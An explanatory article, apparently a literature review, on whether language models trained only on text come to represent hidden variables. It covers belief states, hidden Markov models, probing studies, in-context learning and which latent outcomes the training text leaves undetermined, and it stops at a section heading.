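# Latent concepts in language models trained only on text, and the inductive biases that select them

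## Latent variables, text-only training and inductive bias

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. It learns these probabilities from a large body of writing, usually by predicting the next word from the words before it. A text-only model learns only from writing, while many of the largest systems now also learn from images and sound.

Text is shaped by things it often does not state, such as the topic of a page, the mood of its author or the state of the game that a commentator is describing. A latent variable is a quantity of this kind, which helps to generate the text but never appears in the training data. A latent concept is a latent variable, or one of its values, that a model may come to represent. Researchers want to know which latent concepts a text-only model acquires. When several accounts of the hidden causes fit the text equally well, something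 other than the text has to decide between them, and in machine learning this is called inductive bias.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2024) defines a language as a probability distribution over sequences of symbols, and a language model as a second distribution built to approximate the first. Nobody can write down the true distribution of English, so a very large sample of text stands in for it. The model learns from this sample by next-token prediction. At each position, it uses the preceding tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that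 did come next.

The score that training lowers is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens it is

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | tokens 1 to t − 1)

with the sum running over all positions t. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 every time would have a loss of zero, and a probability of one half costs 0.69. Real text keeps the loss above zero, because most contexts allow more than one continuation. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, rewrite the objective context by context: for each distinct context in the corpus, the model has to match the frequencies with which different tokens followed it. Written this way, the training signal plainly consists of contexts and next tokens and nothing else. Nobody supplies labels such as "noun", "animal" or "female".

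Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer starts with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already at that position, and this running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of this vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, then exponentiates the results and divides by their total to get probabilities. The model's intermediate numbers, including the residual stream, are called its activations. If a transformer represents a latent variable while processing a text, that representation would be in its activations.

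### A diary and the weather behind it

Researchers use structural causal models to define exactly what it means for a hidden variable to cause a text. A structural causal model is a directed graph of variables, in which arrows run from causes to their possible effects, together with a rule for setting each variable's value. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) introduces the idea with an example in which whether office workers bring an umbrella depends on the weather, the forecast and whether they are running late.

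A diary is closer to the case of text. Suppose someone keeps a dated diary and writes about umbrellas, wet shoes and gardening, but never about the weather. The date influences the weather, since some months are wetter than others. The weather and whether the writer had the day off both influence the entry. The date and the day off are exogenous, meaning that the causal model leaves their causes unexplained, so they have no incoming arrows. The date and the words of the entry are observed, while the weather and the day off are latent. The day off can be both exogenous and latent because "exogenous" concerns a variable's causes and "latent" concerns whether it appears in the data.

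Missing arrows are also informative. The lack of an arrow from the weather to the day off means that rain never gets the writer out of work. The arrows also show the direction of cause and effect, which a table of correlations does not. If someone could make every day dry, the entries would change, but rewriting the entries would not change the weather.

For sequences, the most common model of this kind is the hidden Markov model. It has a hidden state at each step, and the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each state also has its own probabilities for the observable symbol it emits. In a simplified version of the diary, each undated entry is a single word, either "umbrella" or "garden". A rainy day is followed by another rainy day with probability 0.7, and a dry day by another dry day with probability 0.8, so 40% of days are rainy in the long run. The writer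 uses "umbrella" with probability 0.9 on a rainy day and 0.2 on a dry day.

The probability of reading "umbrella" on two successive days is then a sum over the four possible weather histories. Rain on both days contributes 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.2268, the two mixed histories contribute 0.0216 each, and two dry days contribute 0.0192, for a total of 0.2892. Since the probability of "umbrella" on any single day is 0.48, the chance of another "umbrella" after the first is 0.2892 / 0.48, or about 0.60. After "garden" it is only about 0.37. This dependence comes entirely from the weather, as neither word causes the other. A next-token predictor can still use it to lower its average loss from 0.692 to 0.664 by taking yesterday's word into account. A predictor that kept updating an estimate of the weather by Bayes' rule would lower the loss further.

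*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of the hidden Markov model that emits a token with each transition between states. Each token has a matrix that holds the joint probability of emitting that token and moving from one given state to another. The paper's introductory example has three hidden states and repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Real text is richer, but Shai and colleagues point out that a hidden Markov model with an unlimited number of states can produce arbitrarily sophisticated output.

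A language model only has to approximate the probabilities of the words. Resnik grants that it could in principle do this through internal processes quite unlike the one human writers use to produce text, though he thinks it would be shocking if models this good had captured nothing of the human process. His expectation is reasonable, but it leaves open which parts of that process a model has captured.

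### Four meanings of "latent concept"

Papers use "latent concept" to mean different things. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) acknowledges that definitions vary and applies the term to any latent information that helps a model learn from examples in its prompt. At least four uses need to be distinguished.

Jin and Rinard treat latent concepts as variables in the process that generated the text. Their test case is an artificial world in which a robot moves around an 8 × 8 grid. Each training text contains the starting grid, the final grid and the instructions that lead from one to the other. The grids in between are latent because they explain the text but never appear in it as intermediate steps. To test whether a transformer trained on these texts has learned to represent the missing grids, Jin and Rinard use a probe, a small classifier or regression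 trained to predict a variable from a model's internal activations.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, give this meaning a more general form. They treat concepts as discrete latent variables that together generate the context and the next token. The causal links among these variables can form any pattern without loops. A speaker's intent or tone can be such a variable, since it may shape a sentence without being stated in it. They prove that, under several conditions, the vector a trained model computes for a context is approximately a linear transformation of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given that context. A key condition is that the context and next token together must nearly determine the concepts' values. A one-word diary entry gives too little information about the weather to meet this condition, so the proof does not guarantee the approximation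 in that case.

A concept can also be a topic or task that a whole document shares. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) addresses how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt with no change to its parameters. It proposes that one concept is drawn for each document and sets the transition probabilities of the hidden Markov model that generates the text. A short biography, for instance, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", a model that infers the biography pattern can complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". The concept differs from the hidden states. In the diary example, the hidden state is today's weather and the concept is the climate, which makes rain persistent in one writer's diary and rare in another's.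 Both help to generate the text, so Xie and colleagues' concept is a special case of Jin and Rinard's, one that stays fixed for the length of a document. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) still uses the term this way, for concepts that a model learns in its initial training and that prompts later evoke.

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) starts with the model instead. BERT is an older transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words, using the text on both sides of the gap. Dalvi and colleagues took about 210,000 word occurrences from news sentences and grouped BERT's activation vectors for them into 1,000 clusters by similarity. Annotators then examined 279 clusters from the final layer. They could attach a linguistic meaning to 243, which counted as latent concepts, but not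 to the other 36. Some of the concepts were very specific. For example, decimal numbers used as percentages fell into one cluster and those used for sums of money into another.

In the fourth meaning, a concept is a pattern in the statistics of the corpus. Zhao and Thrampoulidis build a table with a row for every word and a column for every context. An entry is 1 if the word follows the context anywhere in the corpus and 0 otherwise. They subtract each column's average and then apply singular value decomposition, which breaks the table into independent patterns, ranked by strength, and they call each pattern a concept. In a toy corpus of sentences about organisms, the strongest pattern separates plants from animals and the next separates mammals from other animals. They acknowledge that many patterns in a real corpus can't be interpreted this way, and they expect the categories people recognise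 to appear as combinations of several patterns. Their theory of how training picks up these patterns is separate from this definition.

From here on, "latent concept" has Jin and Rinard's meaning, a variable in the process that generated the text. A cluster in a model's activations need not correspond to any such variable. Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 of their clusters with ready-made linguistic categories and counted a match when 90% of a cluster's words belonged to one category. About 30% of the clusters matched a part of speech, and 23% matched a pattern of upper and lower case. A cluster of capitalised words reflects a visible regularity in the text, and it would appear in the diary whatever the weather had been. Dalvi and colleagues also set the number of clusters by hand, to avoid both very large and very small groups. A different number would have moved some of the boundaries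 without any change in the causes of the text.

Clustering can also split up or miss a variable that the model does represent. For example, a model might represent the chance of rain as a position along one direction in its residual stream, ranging continuously from certainly dry to certainly wet. A clustering method could cut that range into arbitrary pieces, or miss it altogether because some other property of the words separates the vectors more. Clustering is good for finding candidates that nobody thought of beforehand, but showing that a candidate is a cause of the text requires independent knowledge of how the text was produced. This is why so much of the evidence comes from artificial languages.

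### Inductive bias, before and after training

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis to another when both fit its data equally well. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 continues with 32 if each number is double the last. But the same numbers also count the regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of n points on its edge and no three lines cross at one point inside. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six give 31. Both rules fit the five numbers, so more study of them can't show which is right, yet most people say 32 without hesitating.

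A learning method's inductive bias is the set of functions it tends to learn from limited data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem: if any function could have generated the data, no learning method beats another on average on unseen cases. A method that does well on some kinds of problem must therefore favour some functions over others, so having a bias is not a fault as long as it suits the problem.

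Some biases are absolute, while others are preferences that further data can overrule. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the example of a program that can only fit straight lines. If the true relation is a curve such as y = x², the program will keep making errors however much data it receives. By contrast, someone who expects 32 after 16 but reads 31 will drop the doubling rule at once. For language models, preferences are usually more interesting, since a large transformer can fit many rules and the question is which one it learns.

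Part of a model's inductive bias is set before training begins. The architecture, the general plan of the network, makes some functions easier to express than others. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filter across an image, so it favours functions that treat a shape the same way wherever it appears. The initialisation, the mostly random values that the parameters start with, places the network nearer to some solutions than to others. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters step by step, may reach one of several equally good solutions long before the rest. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also counts changes to the training data, such as adding rotated copies of pictures, as a source of inductive bias, because adding them assumes that rotation doesn't change the answer.

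Once training starts, a model's parameters are no longer random, and what it has already learned affects how it responds to later data. This is its acquired bias. If one copy of a transformer were trained on computing manuals full of powers of two and another on textbooks about counting regions and diagonals, the first would probably continue 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with 32, and the second might well continue it with 31. The two copies have the same architecture, initialisation and optimiser, so the difference can only come from their training data.

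Vafa and colleagues measured acquired bias in a case from physics. They trained a transformer on the coordinates of simulated planets until it predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems absent from its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples giving the force on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have generalized from these examples according to his law of gravity, but this one generalized according to a formula that bore no resemblance to that law. Because the model was trained on coordinates rather than words, the result does not carry over directly to text, but it shows that a model can predict accurately without acquiring the hoped-for bias.

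When a trained language model prefers one reading of ambiguous data, the preference may come from the transformer architecture or from the billions of sentences the model has already processed. These two sources of bias are hard to tell apart by observing the model's behavior. Experimenters can separate them by training the same architecture from scratch on different earlier data, or different architectures on the same data. Both experiments are affordable with small models and artificial languages, but very expensive at the scale of commercial systems.

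The diary's one-word entries don't determine what the hidden variable is, which leaves room for inductive bias. The entries would have exactly the same probabilities if the hidden variable were not the weather but whether the writer's car was in the garage, provided that it stayed there for several days at a time and the writer took the umbrella whenever they had to walk. No number of one-word entries could rule this out, but longer ones might, if wet shoes and cancelled picnics appeared on the same days as the umbrella. In *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, Cui and Xu (2026) prove a related result: almost everywhere in a broad family of statistical models, slightly different settings of the model produce exactly the same observable data, but this ambiguity shrinks faster than any power of the number of observed variables as that number grows.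 Their theorem concerns alternatives that are very close together. Rain and a broken car are far apart, and whether richer text distinguishes them depends on what the writer mentions. For any latent concept, we therefore need to find out what the text determines and what settles the rest.

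## Why predicting text can require tracking a hidden variable

A text-only model gets credit for putting high probability on the next token, and for nothing else. The usual argument that it will come to represent hidden variables all the same has four premises:

1. The latent variable changes the odds of later tokens, even for a reader who knows all the earlier ones.
2. A predictor that infers the variable from the earlier tokens therefore has a lower loss than one that ignores it.
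3. Training finds such a predictor.
4. What this predictor computes counts as representing the variable.

We can use simple arithmetic to work out when a hidden variable affects the loss, but we need experiments to learn whether training produces a predictor that tracks the variable. Whether such a predictor also represents the variable depends partly on how we define "represent."

### A diary that rewards a guess about the weather

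In a simpler diary than the one above, each day's entry is a single word, either "walk" or "book". Every day is either sunny or rainy, and the weather stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8. The entry is "walk" with probability 0.6 on a sunny day and 0.2 on a rainy day. Before opening the diary, a reader considers sun and rain equally likely, so the probability that the first word is "walk" is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40.

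If the first word is indeed "walk", Bayes' rule raises the probability that the day was sunny to 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The weather may have changed by the next day, whose probability of sun is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The chance of a second "walk" is then 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.46. As with the umbrellas, one entry changes the odds of the next only through the weather. The same calculation works for longer histories:

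| Entries so far | Probability of sun on the next day | Chance that the next word is "walk" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| walk | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| book | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| walk, walk | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| walk, book | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| book, walk | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| book, book | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The histories "walk, book" and "book, walk" contain the same words but justify different forecasts, because the more recent entry is better evidence about tomorrow's weather. A reader who only counted walks would make the same forecast from both.

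These forecasts lower the loss only slightly. A predictor that always gives "walk" a probability of 0.40 has an average loss of 0.673. Using the last entry reduces it to 0.668, and using the last two reduces it to 0.667.

Now suppose the writer goes for a walk with probability 0.4 whatever the weather. Reading "walk" leaves the probability of sun at 0.5 and the probability of another "walk" at 0.4. Even a reader with a complete weather record could not get the loss below 0.673. The weather is as persistent as before, but tracking it no longer improves prediction.

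Tracking the weather can also be useless when it does affect every entry. Suppose the original habits hold, but each day's weather is a fresh coin toss. The word "walk" still shows that its own day was probably sunny, but it is no evidence about the next day, so the forecast stays at 0.40. Tracking a hidden variable therefore helps prediction only if the variable affects tokens still to come and the earlier tokens carry information about it.

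### Belief states and how to update them

The middle column of the table gives belief states. A belief state is the probability distribution over a latent variable's values, given the text read so far. With only two kinds of weather, a single number specifies it. Shai and colleagues write the update as one formula. Let η be the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities. Let T(x) be token x's table of joint probabilities, as described earlier, with a row for each current state and a column for each next one. After token x, the belief state becomes

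new η = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x))

In the diary's table for "walk", the row for sun contains 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the row for rain contains 0.04 and 0.16. Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by this table gives (0.26, 0.14). These add up to 0.40, the chance that "walk" comes first. Dividing both by 0.40 gives (0.65, 0.35), as before.

The formula uses only the old belief state and the new word, so a reader could discard each page after reading it, keep only the belief state, which is one number, and forecast the next entry as well as someone with the whole diary. Statisticians call such a summary a predictive sufficient statistic. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, use this idea to work out what the internal vector of a perfect next-token predictor should contain. If every token is drawn independently from one distribution with unknown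 parameters, the vector needs only summary figures such as the mean and variance so far. For a hidden Markov model, it needs only the belief state. If the data come from one of several candidate sources, it needs only the probability of each candidate.

The derivation shows that a belief state is enough for prediction, but it leaves open whether a predictor must have one. In the diary example, a predictor must have one in a sense, because the chance of "walk" is always 0.2 plus 0.4 times the probability of sun. Anyone who gets the chance of "walk" exactly right can therefore calculate the probability of sun.

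For other processes, Shai and colleagues draw on computational mechanics, a theory of how much information optimal prediction requires. An optimal predictor must distinguish any two histories that lead to different futures, even if the next token has the same probabilities after both. Take a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but a predictor that doesn't retain the first bit cannot determine the third. The proof applies to recurrent networks, which carry a running summary forward. A transformer can access earlier tokens through attention, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is much less obvious.

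A model can also predict almost optimally without tracking the hidden variable. On the diary, a lookup table with eight rows, one for each possible run of three entries, comes within about 0.0001 of the best possible loss without calculating anything about the weather. So even when tracking a variable would lower the loss, a trained model may not track it.

### What small transformers learn

A transformer can at least approximate the calculation, even though belief updates come one after another and a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a construction that combines the updates in a branching tree, so the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. This leaves open whether training produces anything similar.

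Shai and colleagues tested this with a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two. Each state has a matching token, which appears with probability 0.85 when the process arrives there. A belief state over the three hidden states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token moves the point by a different rule, and the points reached by all possible token sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

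They trained a four-layer transformer on the tokens alone, calculated the exact belief state for every input, and used linear regression to predict it from the final residual stream. The regression recovered the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually over training and still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, every predicted point collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not imposed the shape itself.

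However, Mess3 can't show that the model represents more than next-token probabilities. Balcells, Lee and colleagues point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) that Mess3's belief states and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so a model that represented only the probabilities would pass the same test.

The three-bit process described above, which Shai and colleagues call RRXOR, can distinguish tracking belief states from tracking next-token probabilities, because many of its 36 belief states share the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states closely matched distances between the true belief states, with an R² of 0.95 (R² is the share of variation that a fit accounts for). For distances between next-token probabilities, R² was only 0.31. The full pattern appeared only when all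 layers were taken together. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without a linear layout, so their theory alone could not have established that training would produce one.

Zhang and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on a hidden Markov model with four states and 64 tokens. They found that the belief about the next state, which is needed for prediction, was easier to recover from the network than a related quantity. A linear probe on the vector for a text recovered this belief with 90.8% accuracy. A probe for the state at that step in the single most likely sequence of hidden states reached only 80.8%, even when the vector also took in the next token. Transformers can also track more than one hidden process at a time. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), two processes influenced each other, and linear probes recovered beliefs about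 both with an R² of at least 0.992.

All these networks were trained only on the process in question, and finding a belief state in their activations does not show that they use it. Balcells and colleagues addressed both limitations by testing six existing language models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They prompted the models with 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed and so unlikely to occur in the training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² values from 0.83 to 0.99. They then replaced the belief state in the models' later layers with a different one. This moved the models' predictions towards those that fitted the inserted belief, while inserting a random belief had no such effect.

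These models only approximate the ideal. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were typically about as accurate as those of a rule based on the last three to five letters. For most of the process families, probes also did surprisingly well on sequences with no long-range structure. A belief state contains the next-token probabilities, so changing one changes the other, and the interventions therefore do not show whether the rest of the belief state affects later forecasts.

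### Inferring a concept from a prompt

In these experiments with ready-made models, the prompt had to reveal the process as well as its current state. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits Xie and colleagues with the first Bayesian account of how models learn from prompts. Their hidden variable is the concept behind a whole document, and the ideal forecast is an average over concepts:

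p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Each example in the prompt shifts weight towards the concepts that make that example likely. With enough examples, one concept dominates and determines the forecast. Predicting real text calls for inferring both the concept and the current state within it. The research group Simplex studies this combination in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*.

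Prompts, however, contain jumps that are unusual in ordinary documents. A list of names and nationalities jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which a biography would hardly do, and such jumps are misleading evidence about the concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still converges on the best answer if each example provides more evidence against every rival concept than the jump between examples can obscure. They call this condition distinguishability. The evidence against a rival is the sum, over the example's tokens, of how far its predictions diverge from those of the prompt's concept. Longer examples therefore help, because each token can add evidence while the misleading effect of the jump stays fixed.

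The proof assumes a model that has fitted its training distribution exactly. To test real training, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents, about 10 million tokens, from a mixture of five concepts. Transformers trained on them completed prompts more accurately when the prompts contained more and longer examples. When all the training documents shared one concept, extra examples did not improve accuracy. As with the diary in which walks don't depend on the weather, a model can reach the lowest possible loss on this corpus without inferring a concept, and the trained model had not learned to infer one. Learning from prompts also failed when the training documents had random transitions, and when the prompts came from concepts absent from training.

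The same experiments show that models with almost the same loss can differ in how accurately they complete prompts. In one setting, a 12-layer transformer reached a loss of 1.33 on unseen documents and completed 81% of prompts correctly. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but completed 96% correctly. Xie and colleagues suggest that an LSTM's structure may be more similar to a hidden Markov model. If so, the network's architecture affected how well it inferred the concept.

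Large language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly when they learn from prompts. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports evidence that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Roughly, if such a learner generates examples from its own forecasts and updates on them, its forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction. The violation is a good objection to the claim that learning from prompts is Bayesian inference, but a weaker objection to the claim that models track hidden variables approximately, which is all we could expect from imperfect training.

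In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2026) looked for the inferred concept inside the network. One of their prompts is "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Mumbai, New Delhi. Shanghai," and the right continuation is "Beijing". The country links each city to its capital but does not appear in the prompt. A model might infer the country first or go straight from city to capital.

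Hong and colleagues copied activations between prompts in Google's openly available model Gemma-2-27B. For example, the source prompt might pair universities with telephone codes, and the receiving prompt cities with capitals. Copying the output of two attention heads in one layer moved the capital of the source prompt's country into the model's ten most likely answers in at least 73% of cases, from a typical rank in the hundreds or thousands. The source prompt contained no capitals, so the heads must have carried something like the country itself. The effect was much weaker with only two examples in the prompt.

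Countries are hidden only from the prompt, since their names appear constantly in the training data. An experiment by Hong and colleagues comes closer to a true latent variable. They trained two-layer transformers on pairs such as "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5", in which the second number exceeds the first by a fixed offset that the sequence never states. The average activations for different offsets lay almost perfectly along a line, in order of size. Moving the activations to a point between two offsets made the model add an amount in between. The model had learned to represent the offsets as quantities from number tokens alone.

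### A hidden variable planted in ordinary-looking text

Artificial sequences make the hidden variable easy to check, but they don't much resemble prose. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, a single-author preprint from August, Jerpelea (2026) tries to combine a known variable with realistic text. Jerpelea has one language model, the teacher, write a corpus under a hidden influence, then trains a second model, the student, from scratch on that corpus.

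Jerpelea steered the teacher, Gemma-2-2B, by adding a vector to its residual stream while it generated text. The vectors came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Jerpelea picked eight directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, tend not to occur together in natural text, and change the teacher's choice of words. Their meanings did not matter, except that less obvious ones were preferable.

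Exactly one direction is active at each token, and the latent variable is which one. It follows a Markov chain on a ring of directions. At each step, the active direction stays the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switches to one of its two neighbours, so a direction stays active for about 20 tokens on average. The corpus contains 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, about 102 million tokens in total, and reads like slightly clumsy web prose.

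Jerpelea also calculated the exact belief state at every token. The calculation assumes an ideal observer who knows the switching probabilities and the probability the teacher gives each token under each of the eight directions. To make the calculation possible, the teacher reprocesses the earlier text at each step without steering, so each token depends only on the visible text and the currently active direction. Even the ideal observer identifies the active direction correctly only 76.2% of the time, because each token carries little evidence about it.

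The student is a transformer with 110 million parameters that saw only the text. A linear probe on its best layer recovered the ideal observer's belief state with an R² of 0.49. The direction the probe rated most probable was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. This is about three quarters of the ideal observer's score. A large gap between the student and the ideal observer is unsurprising, since the student had to learn the effects of the eight directions from the text.

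Two control students help explain the result. The first was trained on text that the same teacher wrote without steering. Its activations fit the belief states poorly, although they predicted the active direction somewhat better than chance, presumably because the eight directions also occur in ordinary language. The second was trained on text steered with the same eight directions and persistence, but the steering could jump to any of the other seven directions instead of only the neighbouring ones. Its R² on the ring documents was 0.41, and its accuracy was 52%.

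Most of what the probe recovers therefore doesn't depend on knowing the ring. After several tokens under one direction, the words alone are enough to identify it. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 of R² to knowledge of which switches are possible. This is supported by the two students' results coinciding before the first switch in each document, where knowledge of the ring should help little because nothing has moved along it yet. However, 0.08 is a small difference between two individual models.

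Jerpelea also tested whether the student arranges the eight directions in a ring, by averaging its activations over all tokens written under each direction. In layers 9 to 11, the eight averages formed a circle in the right order. Jerpelea then found that this could be an artefact. Just after a switch from direction 2 to direction 3, the activations may still reflect direction 2. Because switches only happen between neighbouring directions, averaging would then pull each point towards its neighbours, which alone would produce a circle.

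Restricting the averages to the opening stretch of each document removes traces of earlier directions. With this restriction, the circle vanished from the two main axes of variation. To look for a weaker ring, Jerpelea fitted a circular pattern to the eight points in each of their 2,520 possible orders around a ring. The true order fitted best for the student but fell in the middle of the range for both controls. In the student, it accounted for 38% of the variation among the points, compared with an average of two sevenths, or 29%, across all orders, so the ring is detectable but faint.

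This ring may also be a by-product of the belief states. A reader who is fairly sure that direction 3 is active cannot rule out a recent, unnoticed switch, and so gives directions 2 and 4 more probability than direction 7, even in the opening stretch, where no switch has happened. If the residual stream encodes such beliefs linearly, the average points will shift towards their neighbours even if the student has not separately arranged the directions in a ring. Either way, the student has learned something about which switches are possible, which is not stated anywhere in the text.

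Jerpelea acknowledges that the evidence for the ring is correlational, with no interventions on the student, and comes from one pattern of switching, one teacher and one set of directions. Jerpelea also acknowledges that the experiment shows that a transformer picks up a hidden variable someone has put into prose, but does not show that it picks up those already there.

### Sufficient for prediction, but of what?

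A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the models represent hidden variables in the world. A sufficient statistic for prediction has to preserve the differences that matter for predicting future text, which need not be the ones that matter in the world. Suppose that the diary's dry days are either clear or overcast. If the writer walks equally often on both, and rain is equally likely to follow either, an optimal predictor does not need to distinguish them. Its statistic need only track the category "dry", which is coarser than the actual weather.

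The statistic can also have more states than the process that generates the text. The diary has two kinds of weather but many belief states, and RRXOR has five hidden states but 36 belief states. The extra states describe what a reader knows about the hidden state, and nothing in the process itself corresponds to them.

The text also doesn't single out one set of hidden states, since infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences with the same probabilities. Shai and colleagues reply that every process has a minimal representation, and that we should expect a transformer to learn belief states over that one. This is a reasonable account of which mathematical structure the model will contain, but it identifies the structure only by its consequences for text. Researchers know what the structure stands for only when they chose the hidden process themselves. Otherwise they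 have to guess, and the transformer that predicted orbits without acquiring Newton's law shows that such guesses can be wrong.

Richer text narrows the gap, because a statistic that also had to predict the wet shoes and cancelled picnics could stand for fewer things other than the weather. A model that computes such a statistic and uses it in its forecasts represents the weather in the modest but useful sense that its internal state varies with the evidence about the weather and guides its predictions. However, next-token prediction gives a model no reason to learn differences in the weather that never change the probability of a word.

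## When text leaves the hidden variable undetermined

Two different hidden processes can give exactly the same probability to every possible text. In one of the diaries above, each day's weather is a fresh coin toss, and the writer goes for a walk with probability 0.6 in sun and 0.2 in rain. Suppose a second writer lives where 40% of days are sunny, and walks on every sunny day and never in the rain. In both diaries the chance of "walk" is 0.40 each day, whatever the earlier entries were, so reading more entries can't distinguish the two. But "walk" makes it 75% likely that the day was sunny in the first case, and certain in the second.

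Statisticians usually rule out such ambiguities by restricting the form of the hidden process or collecting extra observations. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) points out that these conditions generally don't hold when a flexible pretrained model generates the text. Many ways of dividing the text into a hidden variable and its effects then fit equally well.

### The robot corpus

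Jin and Rinard's robot world is simple enough that we can work out which hidden values the training text determines. They took the corpus from their earlier study, *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). Each of its million samples contains the starting and final grids, written row by row with one token per square, followed by a program built from five actions: "move", "turn_left", "turn_right", "put_marker" and "pick_marker".

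A transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict these tokens. Because both grids came before the program, the model had to infer the actions from their result. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks.

The causal graph is a chain in which each grid after the first depends on the previous grid and the action taken from it. The starting grid and the actions are exogenous. Estimating the latent grids would help with prediction. For example, if the robot is one square short of its final position and facing it just before the last action, that action is probably "move".

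### Bound and free outcomes

Suppose a program begins with "put_marker" and then "turn_right". Under the true rules, the robot puts down a marker and turns right on the spot. Jin and Rinard offer rival rules, under which "put_marker" means "jump to a random location" and "turn_right" means "return to the last position, put a marker, then turn right". Both sets of rules lead to the same grid after two actions, but they differ on where the robot was after the first. Nobody could tell from this sample alone which set is correct. A program that ended in "put_marker" would show which is, because its final grid would contain the new marker with the robot still in place.

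Jin and Rinard turn this into a definition. Start with a class of causal models that all have the same variables, and keep only those that would generate the training data. Let e be an assignment of values to the exogenous variables, which here means a starting grid and a program. Let v(M, e) be the value that the latent variable v takes in model M under that assignment. The outcome of v under e is free if

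v(M, e) ≠ v(M′, e) for some pair of remaining models M and M′

and bound if all the remaining models agree on it.

The grids after 6 to 10 actions are bound, according to Jin and Rinard, because each is the final grid of some shorter training program. The grids after 1 to 5 actions never appear as final grids, so they are free, as are those after 11 to 15 actions, which occur only in the longer programs used for testing. (Jin and Rinard give the length of the training programs as 6 to 10 actions in one place and 5 to 9 in another. Their list of bound states fits the first.)

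This classification assumes that the training data include every combination of starting grid and program. A million samples can't cover them all, because there are nearly ten million ten-action programs alone. Jin and Rinard's class contains every loop-free causal model over these variables, including models in which an action behaves normally in every observed case and differently in an unobserved one. So, strictly speaking, many outcomes after 6 to 10 actions are also free.

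With a narrower class of rules, the text can determine all of the outcomes. Suppose that each action must have the same effect at every step, and that this effect can depend only on the grid just before it. Repeating "turn left, turn right" three times leaves every grid unchanged, as the final grids of six-action programs confirm. A seven-action program that begins with this sequence therefore shows what its last action does to the starting grid. From enough such programs, a learner could find the effect of every action on every grid and calculate all the intermediate grids, including the early ones. The rival rules fall outside this class because returning to the last position requires information from an earlier grid.

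Whether an outcome is free therefore depends on the allowed hypotheses as well as the data. A transformer has no explicit list of hypotheses, but if it consistently assigns one value to a free outcome, its inductive bias must have selected that value. Using probes, Jin and Rinard found evidence that the model represented free states as well as bound ones.

### What equal probabilities fix inside a model

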